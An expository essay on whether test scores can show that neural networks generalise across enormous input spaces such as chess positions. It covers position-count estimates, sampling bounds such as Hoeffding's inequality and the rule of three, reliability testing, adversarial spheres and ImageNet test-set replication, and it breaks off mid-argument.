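# Judging whether neural networks generalise when the input space is too large to sample

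## The argument and the terms it uses

Generalisation is the ability of a trained system to give correct answers for inputs that were absent from its training. Engineers usually test for it by holding back some labelled examples, running the finished system on them and counting the errors. With neural networks, the held-back examples are often a tiny fraction of the inputs the network could receive. Chess, the standard illustration, has something like 10^40 positions, and nobody can collect, label or even list more than a very small part of them. The argument concludes that a good test score cannot show that a network has learned chess, because the network may have learned something else that agrees with chess on the positions tested.

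### A chess network as a function

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, using adjustable weights, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2020) describes a network by its architecture (how the units connect), its objective (the measure of success on the task) and its learning rule (the procedure that changes the weights to improve that measure).

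A network that evaluates chess positions, for example, takes a position as input and outputs a single number for how well White stands, usually in hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns. Matthew Lai built such a network for his master's thesis, *Giraffe* (2015). *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), an introduction to the field, treats it as the first neural network for the game that came close to succeeding. To compare ways of representing a position, Lai trained networks on 5 million positions to reproduce the score that Stockfish, a strong conventional chess program, gives to each.

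Here *x* is a position, *g(x)* is the right answer and *f(x)* is the network's answer. Training changes the weights little by little so that *f(x)* moves closer to *g(x)* on the training positions. Testing measures the remaining gap on the test set, which contains positions not used in training. Lecture notes from Duke University distinguish the training set from the data space, which contains every possible input of the right format. The data space is also called the input space, and in chess it is so large that sampling it seems hopeless.

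Holding examples back matters because a model can score perfectly on the training set just by memorising it. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares a bad model to a filing cabinet that stores each training example with its answer, so it gets all of those examples right but has no answer for any other input.

In chess, the true value of a position (win, draw or loss with best play on both sides) obeys an exact recursive equation, but nobody can complete the recursion. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, programs stop it early and estimate the value at that point. Lai's *g(x)* was therefore Stockfish's estimate, and a perfect test result would have shown agreement with Stockfish, even where Stockfish was wrong.

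The last basic term is representation, which means the internal variables that a network computes from its input before it computes the output. Poldrack explains it with a photograph of his cat. A grid of grey levels is convenient for calculating the average brightness. A version that marks edges is better for finding objects, and one that gives the probability of a cat at each point shows almost directly whether there is a cat. Each variable is called a feature. Programmers can design features by hand. For example, a chess program can count the pieces of each type and add up the counts with suitable weights. The survey describes an early program with hand-designed features that replaced a table of 10^20 entries with a few dozen weights. A deep network, by contrast, forms most of its features during training, in the layers between input and output.

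Lai wrote that, with good features, positions close together in feature space should have similar evaluations as far as possible. The simplest encoding of a board does this badly. It uses twelve yes-or-no entries for each of the 64 squares, one for each type of piece of each colour, which makes 768 numbers. *Deep Pepper* (2018), a report on another chess program, gives an example in which White is five pawns worse off with the queen on g3 and five pawns better off with the queen on f3, although the two boards differ in only two of the 768 numbers. By contrast, changing one pixel in a photograph of a cat still leaves a photograph of a cat. *Deep Pepper* infers that convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition, cannot learn such sudden changes in evaluation. One example is not enough to support that conclusion, but it does show why the similarity of two boards is a poor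 guide to whether their values are close.

### Where "about 10^40" comes from

A count of chess positions can cover either diagrams or full positions. Gourion (2022), in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion*, calls the contents of the 64 squares a diagram. A position is a diagram plus the side to move, the castling rights and any possible en passant capture. Either is legal if a valid game can reach it from the starting position. Proving that no game can is often difficult, so published figures are bounds and estimates instead of an exact total.

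Claude Shannon made the best-known early estimate of the number of chess positions in 1950. His formula, 64! / (32! × (8!)^2 × (2!)^6), gives about 4.63 × 10^42. It counts the ways to place all 32 pieces on the board, treating each colour's eight pawns as interchangeable, and likewise its two rooks, two knights and two bishops. Shannon rounded this to 10^43, in a passage quoted on the web page *Number of Unique Legal Positions in chess endgames*. The formula includes illegal positions, such as those with pawns on the first rank or both kings in check, and omits every position that follows a capture or a promotion. Shannon's other famous number, 10^120, is an estimate of the lines of play in a game of about forty moves a side. It isn't relevant here because an evaluation network receives a position, not a game.

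Steinerberger (2015), in *On the number of positions in chess without promotion*, calculated an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 on the number of chess positions, allowing any number of captures but no promotions. He confined pawns to the six ranks where they can stand and each bishop to squares of one colour. This bound is the closest thing to a source for "about 10^40", which is also the low end of the usual estimate he reports, 10^40 to 10^50.

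Gourion then cut the bound to less than 4 × 10^37 by analysing the pawns more closely. Pawns on the same file cannot pass one another, and a pawn changes file only when it captures. With all 32 men on the board, no captures have occurred, so every file has one white pawn below one black pawn. Two pawns in a fixed order fit on six squares in 15 ways, so the eight files allow 15^8 arrangements, about 2.56 billion. Gourion's program worked out how each kind of capture can change the order of the pawns and traced the effects down to boards with 24 men.

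In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, John Tromp (2025) estimates the number of legal positions, including those with promoted pieces, by drawing random candidates from a larger set and checking which are legal. The survey of reinforcement learning gives a higher figure of 10^47, which is above the upper bound of 1.78 × 10^46 that Gourion credits to a 1996 proof by Chinchalkar.

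If there are 10^40 positions, a training set of 500 million covers 5 × 10^-32 of them. Using a different count would change the exponent, but the share would still be negligible.

| Count | What it covers | Figure | Share covered by 500 million positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Placements of all 32 men, many of them illegal | 4.63 × 10^42 | about 10^-34 |
| Steinerberger | Diagrams without promotion (upper bound) | 2 × 10^40 | at least 2.5 × 10^-32 |
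| Gourion | Diagrams without promotion (upper bound) | 4 × 10^37 | at least 1.25 × 10^-29 |
| Tromp | All legal positions (estimate) | 4.8 × 10^44 | about 10^-36 |

More effort would not help, because a machine that labelled a billion positions a second would still need about 3 × 10^23 years to label 10^40 of them, roughly twenty trillion times the age of the universe.

The size of the space is nevertheless a poor measure of the positions a chess network has to handle. Delorme (2025), replying in Tromp's thread, complains that positions with several promotions on both sides dominate the total, although players rarely promote more than once in a game. Gourion's bound for boards without promotion is roughly a ten-millionth of Tromp's figure. Another contributor explains that eight identical pawns can stand on 48 squares in about 377 million ways, but there are far more distinct arrangements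 once the pawns have become a mixture of queens, rooks, bishops and knights.

The total without promotions is not a count of the positions that come up in play either. In the chess.com thread *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp answers a similar complaint by saying that most boards without promotion look weird too, and that the restriction excludes many positions from real human games.

The argument leaves out the input distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which inputs arise in a given use. In Tromp's total, a board with six black knights counts as much as the board after White's first move. At a chess club, the board after White's first move turns up every evening and the one with six black knights perhaps never. Likewise, Poldrack's cat photograph has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 grey levels each, so there are 256 to the power of 1.5 million possible pictures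 of that size, and nearly all of them look like static.

### The five premises

In *Chess Training*, a forum thread from August 2021, Graham Laight pointed out that even billions of training positions are a tiny fraction of the possible chess positions. He added that a network may misjudge a position even after training on a similar one, because a small difference can change the correct evaluation. Laight was trying to explain why, in his view, top players still judged a position at a glance better than networks did. He conceded that he could not prove his explanation, and he drew no conclusion about testing.

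Poldrack's argument applies to both brains and machines. A system that only recorded the right response to each input would need at least one entry for every possible input. One pixel with 256 grey levels has 256 possible values, two pixels have 65,536 combinations, and each further pixel multiplies the total by 256. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, a phrase that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves sensibly in such a space must contain a representation that reflects the structure of the world.

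The case below against relying on tests combines points from Laight and Poldrack and adds a step about learned features. Neither of them sets out the full case.

1. Any sample that anyone can collect covers a negligible share of the input space.
2. The right answers at the sampled inputs fix nothing about the right answers elsewhere, unless one adds an assumption.
3. The usual assumption is low effective dimension: the right answer depends on far fewer coordinates than the input has.
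4. When a network learns its own representation, the choice of relevant coordinates is itself an inference from the sample.
5. So testing alone cannot validate the representation.

For chess and for photographs, premise 1 is arithmetic.

Premise 2 is a point of logic, as the lookup table illustrates. A full row of entries places no constraint on the empty row below it. People usually fill the gap by assuming that similar inputs have similar answers. The queen on f3 and g3 shows that this assumption can fail, and that it has no content until someone specifies what counts as similar. In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever leads a method to prefer one way of filling the gaps over others that fit the data equally well. Every method that generalises has one. A good bias suits the task, but the sampled answers alone cannot show that it does.

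Premise 3 is a claim about the world. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates used to write down an input, which is 768 for the plain chess encoding and about 1.5 million for the cat photograph. The effective dimension is the number of coordinates on which the data or the correct answer depends, and the hope is that it is much smaller. Poldrack bases this hope on physics. Following Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, he holds that the laws behind everyday scenes are low-dimensional, act locally and stay the same under various transformations, so that a cat rotated by three degrees is the same cat. This is persuasive for photographs but does little to support the hope for chess, where people invented the rules, a bishop acts across the whole board at once, and shifting a piece by one square can reverse the evaluation of a position. If the value of a chess position has low effective dimension,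 the reason must lie in the game itself rather than in physics.

Premise 4 distinguishes older programs from current ones. In older programs, a programmer wrote down the features, such as material, king safety and mobility. The training data determined only the weight of each one, and a strong player could read the list and object that something was missing. In current programs, the features form in the hidden layers, so the same few million positions must determine both what the network measures and how much each measurement counts. There is no list to read, and the assumption that premise 3 requires is itself learned from the data.

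Premise 5 is the one people disagree about. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives it some support by comparing two networks that output exactly the same picture of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks by small corrections to the weights. Their internal representations were very different. The conventionally trained network showed a disorder that the paper calls "fractured entangled representation", which was largely absent from the evolved one. Identical outputs therefore do not guarantee similar representations. This does not settle whether the disorder does any harm. For large models, the paper suggests only that it may be degrading abilities such as generalisation.

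Poldrack reasons in the opposite direction. He accepts the first three premises but argues that a network with only millions of parameters could not do so well on new images unless it had learned a projection into the low-dimensional region where natural images lie. His example is the same cat, which is wearing a hat. VGG19, a leading image network of 2014, gave a 19% probability to "Siamese cat" and 10% to "bath towel". A commercial system of 2019 gave "cat" 99.5%, although it had almost certainly never trained on a cat in a hat. One photograph proves little, but the inference is reasonable. If hardly any function passes a hard test without having learned the right structure, then passing is good evidence of that structure. The dispute over premise 5 is largely about how common it is for functions to pass the test while relying on the wrong features.

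In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on his site Meaningness, David Chapman makes a related complaint about how researchers report results. A common kind of paper, he says, applies some type of network to some type of task and announces that it got Z% correct. He wants to know why it got Z% and what the score implies for similar problems. Without a tested explanation, he argues, the result is an isolated fact. He compares this to a 1950s television advertisement for an automatic dishwasher that cuts from a pile of dirty plates to a stack of clean ones. A viewer who has never come across such a machine might well imagine a robot with two arms at the sink, and conclude that it could vacuum the floor too. The real machine is a box that sprays hot water. It gets glasses shinier than people can, but it can't do any other housework. The viewer misjudges which other tasks are similar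 because that depends on how the machine works, which the advertisement never shows.

Chapman also doubts that the machine learning of his day leads towards general-purpose machines. His point about scores does not rely on that forecast, but it does depend on what "similar problems" means. The five premises have the same weakness, because "generalise" can mean several things.

### Three readings of "generalises"

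Suppose a network like Lai's is trained on positions from club games and tested on positions from other, similar club games, and someone claims that it generalises.

The weakest claim this could express is in-distribution generalisation, which means that the average gap between *f(x)* and *g(x)* is small for new positions drawn with the same probabilities as the training positions. Premise 1 is true but doesn't undermine this claim, because a random sample can measure an average over a space even if it covers very little of it. Tromp's estimate of the number of legal positions relies on the same fact. Premise 5 may also be true without mattering much. A user who only wants few errors on club positions can rely on a fair test without knowing what the hidden layers do, as long as the positions keep coming from the same source.

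A stronger claim is out-of-distribution generalisation, which means a small average gap on positions that arise with different probabilities than in club games, such as those from composed chess problems, correspondence games or a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. The original test set may contain few such positions or none, so a score on club games puts no limit on the error there. In practice, confidence has to rest on a belief about the network's representation, namely that it relies on features that still matter in the new setting. The argument has real force against this kind of claim, though it shows only that the club-game score leaves the question open, not that the network will fail. Someone can collect test positions from the new source, but that answers the question only for that source.

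The strongest claim is that the network is correct on every input in a stated set, such as all legal positions. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a single counterexample refutes it. Image networks with excellent average scores fall well short of this standard. Poldrack cites the familiar case where a change too slight for a person to notice makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. In chess, even an error-free test on 500 million positions would leave practically all of the 10^40 positions unexamined. On this reading the argument succeeds and hardly needs premises 3 and 4, because sampling cannot establish a claim about every member of a set that size, whether people designed the features or the network learned them.

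One person can therefore cite the test score, and another the 10^40 positions, without contradicting each other. Whether the test score is enough depends on how the network is used. It is enough for a program that annotates club games. In a match, however, the opponent influences which positions arise, and will steer towards any type of position they find the network misjudges. The positions then no longer follow the distribution behind the test score, and rare errors that barely affected the average can decide the game.

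## What a random test sample establishes, and what it misses

A poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters usually gets within a few percentage points of the result, even though it reaches a tiny share of a large electorate. Similarly, a random test sample measures a neural network's average error rate as accurately in an enormous input space as in a modest one. Premise 1, that any sample covers a negligible share of the input space, therefore matters less than it appears to. However, a random sample is a poor way to detect rare errors, even when the space is modest.

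### Why the size of the space drops out

Suppose a network gives the wrong answer on a share *p* of its inputs, weighted by how often each input comes up in use. If a tester draws inputs independently at random with the same weighting, each draw has probability *p* of producing an error, so the results behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. When *p* is 3%, they behave the same way whether the network fails on 300 of 10,000 equally likely inputs or on 3 × 10^38 of 10^40.

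Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, turns this into a guarantee. Let *n* be the number of independent draws, *q* the share of errors among them and *ε* the margin the tester can tolerate. Then

P(|*q* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²)

The left side is the probability that the sample's rate differs from the true rate by *ε* or more. The right side depends on the sample size and the margin, but not on the size of the input space. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the right side must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400. If many testers each drew their own 18,400 inputs, at most about one in twenty of their estimates would be off by more than a point.

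A sample of 18,400 draws covers roughly 2 × 10^-36 of a space of 10^40 inputs. The formula gives the same sample size for a space of 10^4 inputs, where a sensible tester would just check all 10,000. Small spaces are easier because they can be tested exhaustively. Once a space is too large for that, making it larger doesn't increase the number of draws needed.

The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error, so a margin of a tenth of a percentage point requires about 1.84 million samples, a hundred times as many as a margin of one point.

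Lai's chess network gave a score in centipawns rather than a right or wrong answer. Hoeffding's inequality still applies if the error has a maximum. If the tester counts any error above 1,000 centipawns as 1,000, then 18,400 positions are enough to estimate the average capped error to within 10 centipawns. Without a cap there is no such guarantee, because a few enormous errors missing from the sample could dominate the true average.

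### Counting chess positions with a million samples

The estimate of about 4.8 × 10^44 legal chess positions, for example, comes from a random sample. Tromp first constructed a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 candidates that is certain to contain every legal position. He numbered the candidates so that he could draw a random whole number and convert it into the corresponding board, which gives every candidate the same chance of being drawn. Peter Österlund adapted his chess program Texel to help decide which of a million random candidates were legal. Tromp reports in the thread *On the number of chess positions* that 56,011 were.

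The precision follows from the binomial formula. In *n* independent draws that each succeed with probability *p*, the share of successes has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.056011 × 0.943989 / 1,000,000), or about 0.00023. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the legal share is 5.60%, give or take 0.045 percentage points. That margin is 0.8% of the share, and the estimated number of legal candidates, which is the share times the number of candidates, has the same 0.8% margin.

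Tromp's numbering contains some positions more than once, so he corrected for this by counting a legal position that occurs *m* times as 1/*m* of a success. The average of 1/*m* was 0.98013. Multiplying 8.7267 × 10^45 by 0.056011 and by 0.98013 gives 4.79 × 10^44, with a margin of 0.04 × 10^44.

A sample of about one candidate in 10^40 gave the total to within 1%. Hoeffding's inequality alone would have given a margin three times as wide, because it has to hold even when *p* is one half, when chance variation is greatest.

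The project also shows how slowly precision improves. A first sample of 10,000 candidates contained 538 legal positions and gave a margin of error of 8%. Sampling a hundred times as many candidates cut that to 0.8%, and Tromp's later sample of two million cut it to 0.6%. Another contributor pointed out that one more digit would take about a hundred times the work, and Tromp replied that two digits were enough for him.

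A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for a wrong formula or a wrong label. Tromp had earlier divided by the average of *m* instead of multiplying by the average of 1/*m*, and obtained (4.676 ± 0.037) × 10^44, an interval that lies entirely below the corrected one. When he reviewed his arguments for the smaller sample, he also found that he had wrongly declared five positions illegal. Similarly, a larger sample would not correct any errors in the Stockfish scores that Lai used as labels.

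Österlund added that sampling works only if the cases being counted are not too rare in the set sampled, a condition that matters more for networks. Had the project started from a loose set of, say, 10^76 arrangements of pieces, only about one in 2 × 10^31 would have been legal. Any sample that fits in a computer would then almost certainly have contained no legal positions, and the count would have failed. A million draws measure a share of 5.6% very well but a share of one in a million very poorly, because they contain only one such case on average. A good network's errors are similarly rare, so a random test sample measures their rate poorly.

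### When the test finds no errors

Suppose a network answers all *n* test inputs correctly. Its error rate need not be zero, but it can't be very high either. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate at which that chance is below 5%. The borderline rate satisfies

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three thousand correct answers in a row support an error rate below one in a thousand, and three million support a rate below one in a million.

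In a space of 10^40 equally likely positions, even an error rate of one in a million means 10^34 failing positions. An error-free run on 500 million positions lowers the upper bound on the error rate to 6 × 10^-9, which still allows up to 6 × 10^31 failures. Pushing the bound below a single failing position would take 3 × 10^40 draws, three times the number of positions, so checking every position would be less work.

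At an error rate of 10^-6, a program that annotates 1,000 ordinary positions a day would make a mistake about once every three years. In a match, however, the program would fail on 10^34 positions, and an opponent could try to steer the game towards them.

Some inputs are far more likely than others, so a network can have a low error rate even if it fails on most possible inputs. For example, it could be wrong on nine tenths of all legal chess positions and still have an error rate of 10^-6 in club play, if those positions hardly ever occur there.

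### Systems that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of random testing long before anyone proposed using a neural network to control a vehicle. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners, which is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. They also mention a processor for urban trains with a limit of 10^-12. Such strict limits are reasonable because even at 10^-9 per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board.

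By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of at most 10^-9 per hour takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so the expected wait for one failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would still be a poor basis for estimating the rate.

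Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the trend can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate against the number of repairs. On those trends, the last fault that a programmer would have to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the mean time to failure that the program had achieved by then, and at the 130th failure it was 70 times. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, but most of the models they review assume that it does not.

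The exception is a task that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly, for which even very demanding targets are within reach. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected test time by multiplying the time per test by the number of inputs in a mission, then dividing by the permitted failure probability. If each test takes a tenth of a second, this comes to 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives a single input a month. Many neural network tasks are of this kind, since a computer can evaluate stored positions or scans far faster than people produce them. The main delay is usually in finding out whether each answer was right, a problem that Butler and Finelli also mention.

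Driverless cars are at the other extreme. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to provide statistical evidence about their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the miles needed to meet three standards of proof, all at 95% confidence, and the time that 100 cars, a larger fleet than any at the time, would take to cover them driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

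| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

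The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^-8. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test driving when the measure is deaths. For crashes and injuries, the distances in the first row were already manageable.

None of these calculations uses the number of possible inputs, even though a car's cameras can produce more different pictures than chess has positions. Deaths are too rare for test driving to establish how often they happen. The conclusion of the argument from 10^40 positions is therefore sound for very reliable systems, but the reason given is wrong. A space of a few billion inputs would cause the same trouble if errors were rare enough and each test expensive enough.

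### Errors that a search finds

Random testing may find no errors for years even when a deliberate search can find one in seconds. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The network has to report which of two spheres a point lies on in a 500-dimensional space. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3, and half the points lie on each. Comparing a point's distance from the centre with a fixed number between 1 and 1.3 always gives the right answer.

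The team trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, then tested it on 10 million new random points from each sphere. It made no errors, so by the rule of three its error rate was below about 1.5 × 10^-7.

Next they searched for points that the network put on the wrong sphere, and found some. Starting from a random point, they calculated which small step would most increase the network's error, took that step, returned to the surface of the sphere and repeated this up to 1,000 times. On the inner sphere, the nearest misclassified point was on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The misclassified points lay exactly on the spheres, so a random draw could in principle have landed on them.

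Errors this rare can be this close to nearly every point because of the geometry of spheres in many dimensions. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap with 1% of the surface reaches down only to a latitude of about 78 degrees, and most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator, wherever the pole is. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so any single coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap with 1% of the surface therefore extends to within about 6 degrees of the equator, which puts it close to nearly every point.

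A cap also keeps a given amount of error as far as possible from a typical point. Gilmer and colleagues use this to prove a limit for every classifier on this task. If *μ* is the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong and *n* is the dimension, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − *μ*)/√*n*, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for an error rate of 10^-7, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles it. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, and the networks' errors were about as far away as the limit allows.

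A simpler network in the same paper shows what the random test missed. This network squares weighted sums of its inputs, and its boundary between the two classes is always an ellipsoid, with one coefficient for each of 500 directions. It makes no errors if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When trained on 50 million points, it had all 500 coefficients in range. When trained on one million, it again made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. The paper gives two sets of figures for this case, 325 coefficients out of range with an estimated error rate of 10^-20, and 394 with 10^-11.

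A random point spreads its length over all the directions, so the errors from coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out and the total is right. A search can find a point that puts most of its length into the directions where the coefficients are too high. By a similar calculation, a classifier in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of its input and still be wrong on only one point in 10^14. This supports premise 5 in a case where the right rule is known. The learned rule had an excellent test result even though it was wrong in most directions, and no random test of practical size would have revealed the error.

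Training can create the problem. Gilmer and colleagues started the simple network with all its coefficients in range, so it made no errors anywhere, and then trained it further. Its average loss on the test set fell, but its worst case rapidly worsened, and after 1,000 steps the search found errors again. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, and a network can achieve this by getting worse in a few directions in which random points rarely lie.

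How much of this carries over to other tasks is less certain. In two dimensions, the same network made no errors on the circles after training on only 100 points. Below 100 dimensions the search found no errors, though it may have missed some. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the team described a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. Geometry would allow errors about five times as far away, so it does not fully explain why the real errors were so close to the digits. Other researchers had already moved errors further away by training on the results of such searches, without lowering the ordinary error rate. The theorem does not apply to chess boards, but searching for errors can still work in board games, and attackers have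 used it to beat strong Go programs.

Later work has mainly shown that better classifiers for the spheres are possible. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes one that makes almost no errors on random points or points found by search, even with a modest amount of training data. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, so the classifier can use a cut-off slightly above 1.41 to link the inner points to one another and leave the outer ones isolated. Choosing that cut-off requires knowledge of the task that nobody has for photographs. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) derives guarantees against small changes to the input, but on the spheres they cover smaller changes than the best possible classifier would withstand.

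*Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that the errors come from local overfitting, meaning that the boundary bends to suit particular training points. It also reports the first errors above 60 dimensions instead of at 100, so the exact threshold deserves little weight. These proposals concern how to build or train the classifier, so the 20 million random tests remain just as weak a guide to what a search for errors would find.

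### The conditions behind the guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality holds if the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the network will receive in use, and if nobody has used them to train or choose the network. These conditions are all easy to break without noticing.

Consecutive positions from one chess game are not independent, because they differ by a single move. Suppose a tester takes 18,400 positions from 230 games, 80 from each. If the network tends to misjudge either all the positions in a game or none of them, the tester effectively has 230 samples, and the margin of error grows from one percentage point to nine. To correct for this, the tester can take one position from each game or calculate the margin from the number of games.

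A test set also needs to be independent of the training data, even if its inputs have the right distribution. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) considers moving each training point to the matching point on the other sphere and changing its label accordingly. When both spheres are equally likely, the resulting set has the same distribution as fresh data. But it is determined entirely by the training points, so Hoeffding's inequality guarantees nothing about the result of testing the network on it.

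A procedure that seems random can still sample from the wrong distribution. In the discussion of Tromp's estimate, Laight proposed generating random chess positions by placing pieces one after another on free squares. Tromp objected that this would introduce biases of unknown size. Even with only the two kings on the board, the white king should stand on a1 more often than on c3, because a king on a1 leaves 60 legal squares for the other king and a king on c3 leaves 55. A program that places the white king on every square with equal probability therefore gets the frequencies wrong from the first piece.

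The distribution of inputs to real software also depends on the user. Littlewood and Strigini remark that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Neural networks have the same difficulty, partly because they can rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer only in the original setting.

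The last condition concerns how the network was selected. Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks and keeps the one with the best test score. The inequality has to hold for all 1,000 at once, so the probability on its right side becomes 1,000 times as large. Because the sample size is in an exponent, a slightly wider margin restores the original probability. With 18,400 samples, the margin grows from 1 percentage point to 1.7. This calculation assumes that the team fixed the list of networks in advance. In practice, researchers look at a score, change the design and test again, so each new network depends a little more on the test set, which in the extreme amounts to training on it.

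For years, researchers in image recognition worked this way, and many expected their scores to be inflated. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most popular collections of labelled pictures. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same sources and giving labellers the same instructions, and then ran existing models on the new pictures.

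On new test images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. The model with the best original ImageNet score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. Chance could not explain the ImageNet drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 new images is at most one percentage point at 95% confidence and two at 99.99%.

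Reuse of the old test set also seems an unlikely cause. If researchers had fitted their models to it, recent models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most rounds of tuning, but they tended to lose less than older ones. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have reduced every model's accuracy by the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

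Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a difference in distribution. ImageNet's creators had shown crowd workers grids of pictures and asked them to select those that belonged to a given class. Recht and colleagues repeated this and recorded what share of workers selected each picture. From the same pool they then assembled three test sets, all with correct labels. On the set that most closely matched the original selection rates, accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. On the set limited to pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower. On the set of the most frequently selected pictures, it was 2.1 points higher.

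A seemingly minor choice about which correct pictures to keep moved the score by 14 points, far more than the usual one-point sampling margin. Each selection rate came from as few as ten workers, so it is noisy, and the closest match may still have been harder than the original. Either way, the margin applies only to one particular way of collecting pictures and does not cover the change in score when another team honestly tries to collect the same kind.

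The finding that reusing a test set does little harm may not hold outside image recognition. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may interact with the test set in too limited a way to fit it closely, or that standard methods, applied to one fixed training set, may produce networks so similar that choosing among them by test score leaves little room for overfitting. They recommend repeating the experiment with language tasks. A model trained on text collected from across the web has no small, fixed training set, and that text may include the test questions and their answers.

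Contamination occurs when test questions appear in the training data, and it can happen even if the developers never look at a test score. Suppose a model would answer 80% of new questions correctly, but 30% of the test questions were in its training data and it has memorised their answers. It will score about 86%. A larger test from the same pool would only narrow the confidence interval around 86%, leaving the true figure of 80% outside it.

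Common chess openings recur in thousands of games, so a random split puts the same opening positions in both the training and test sets. They belong in the test if they will be just as common in the games the network is used on, because the average test error is then a fair estimate of the average error in use. Measuring the network's error on positions it has never seen requires removing from the test set every position that also occurs in the training set.

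## Why unseen inputs are unconstrained without an assumption

A short counting argument proves premise 2, that without an added assumption, the answers on sampled inputs do not constrain the answers on any other inputs. It is harder to establish which assumption is needed and whether anything supports it.

### Counting the functions that fit a sample

Suppose *g(x)* is yes if White wins from chess position *x* with best play, and no otherwise. Numbering 10^40 positions takes about 133 bits, since 2^133 is about 1.09 × 10^40. A function that gives an answer for every position is a list of roughly 2^133 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2^(2^133) such functions.

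Labelling 500 million positions fixes 500 million entries. For any unlabelled position, each list with "yes" there can be paired with one that has "no" there and is otherwise identical, and either both fit the labels or neither does. So exactly half of the functions that fit the labels give "yes" at that position. Another 500 million labels would rule out nearly all of these functions, but those left would still split evenly at every unlabelled position.

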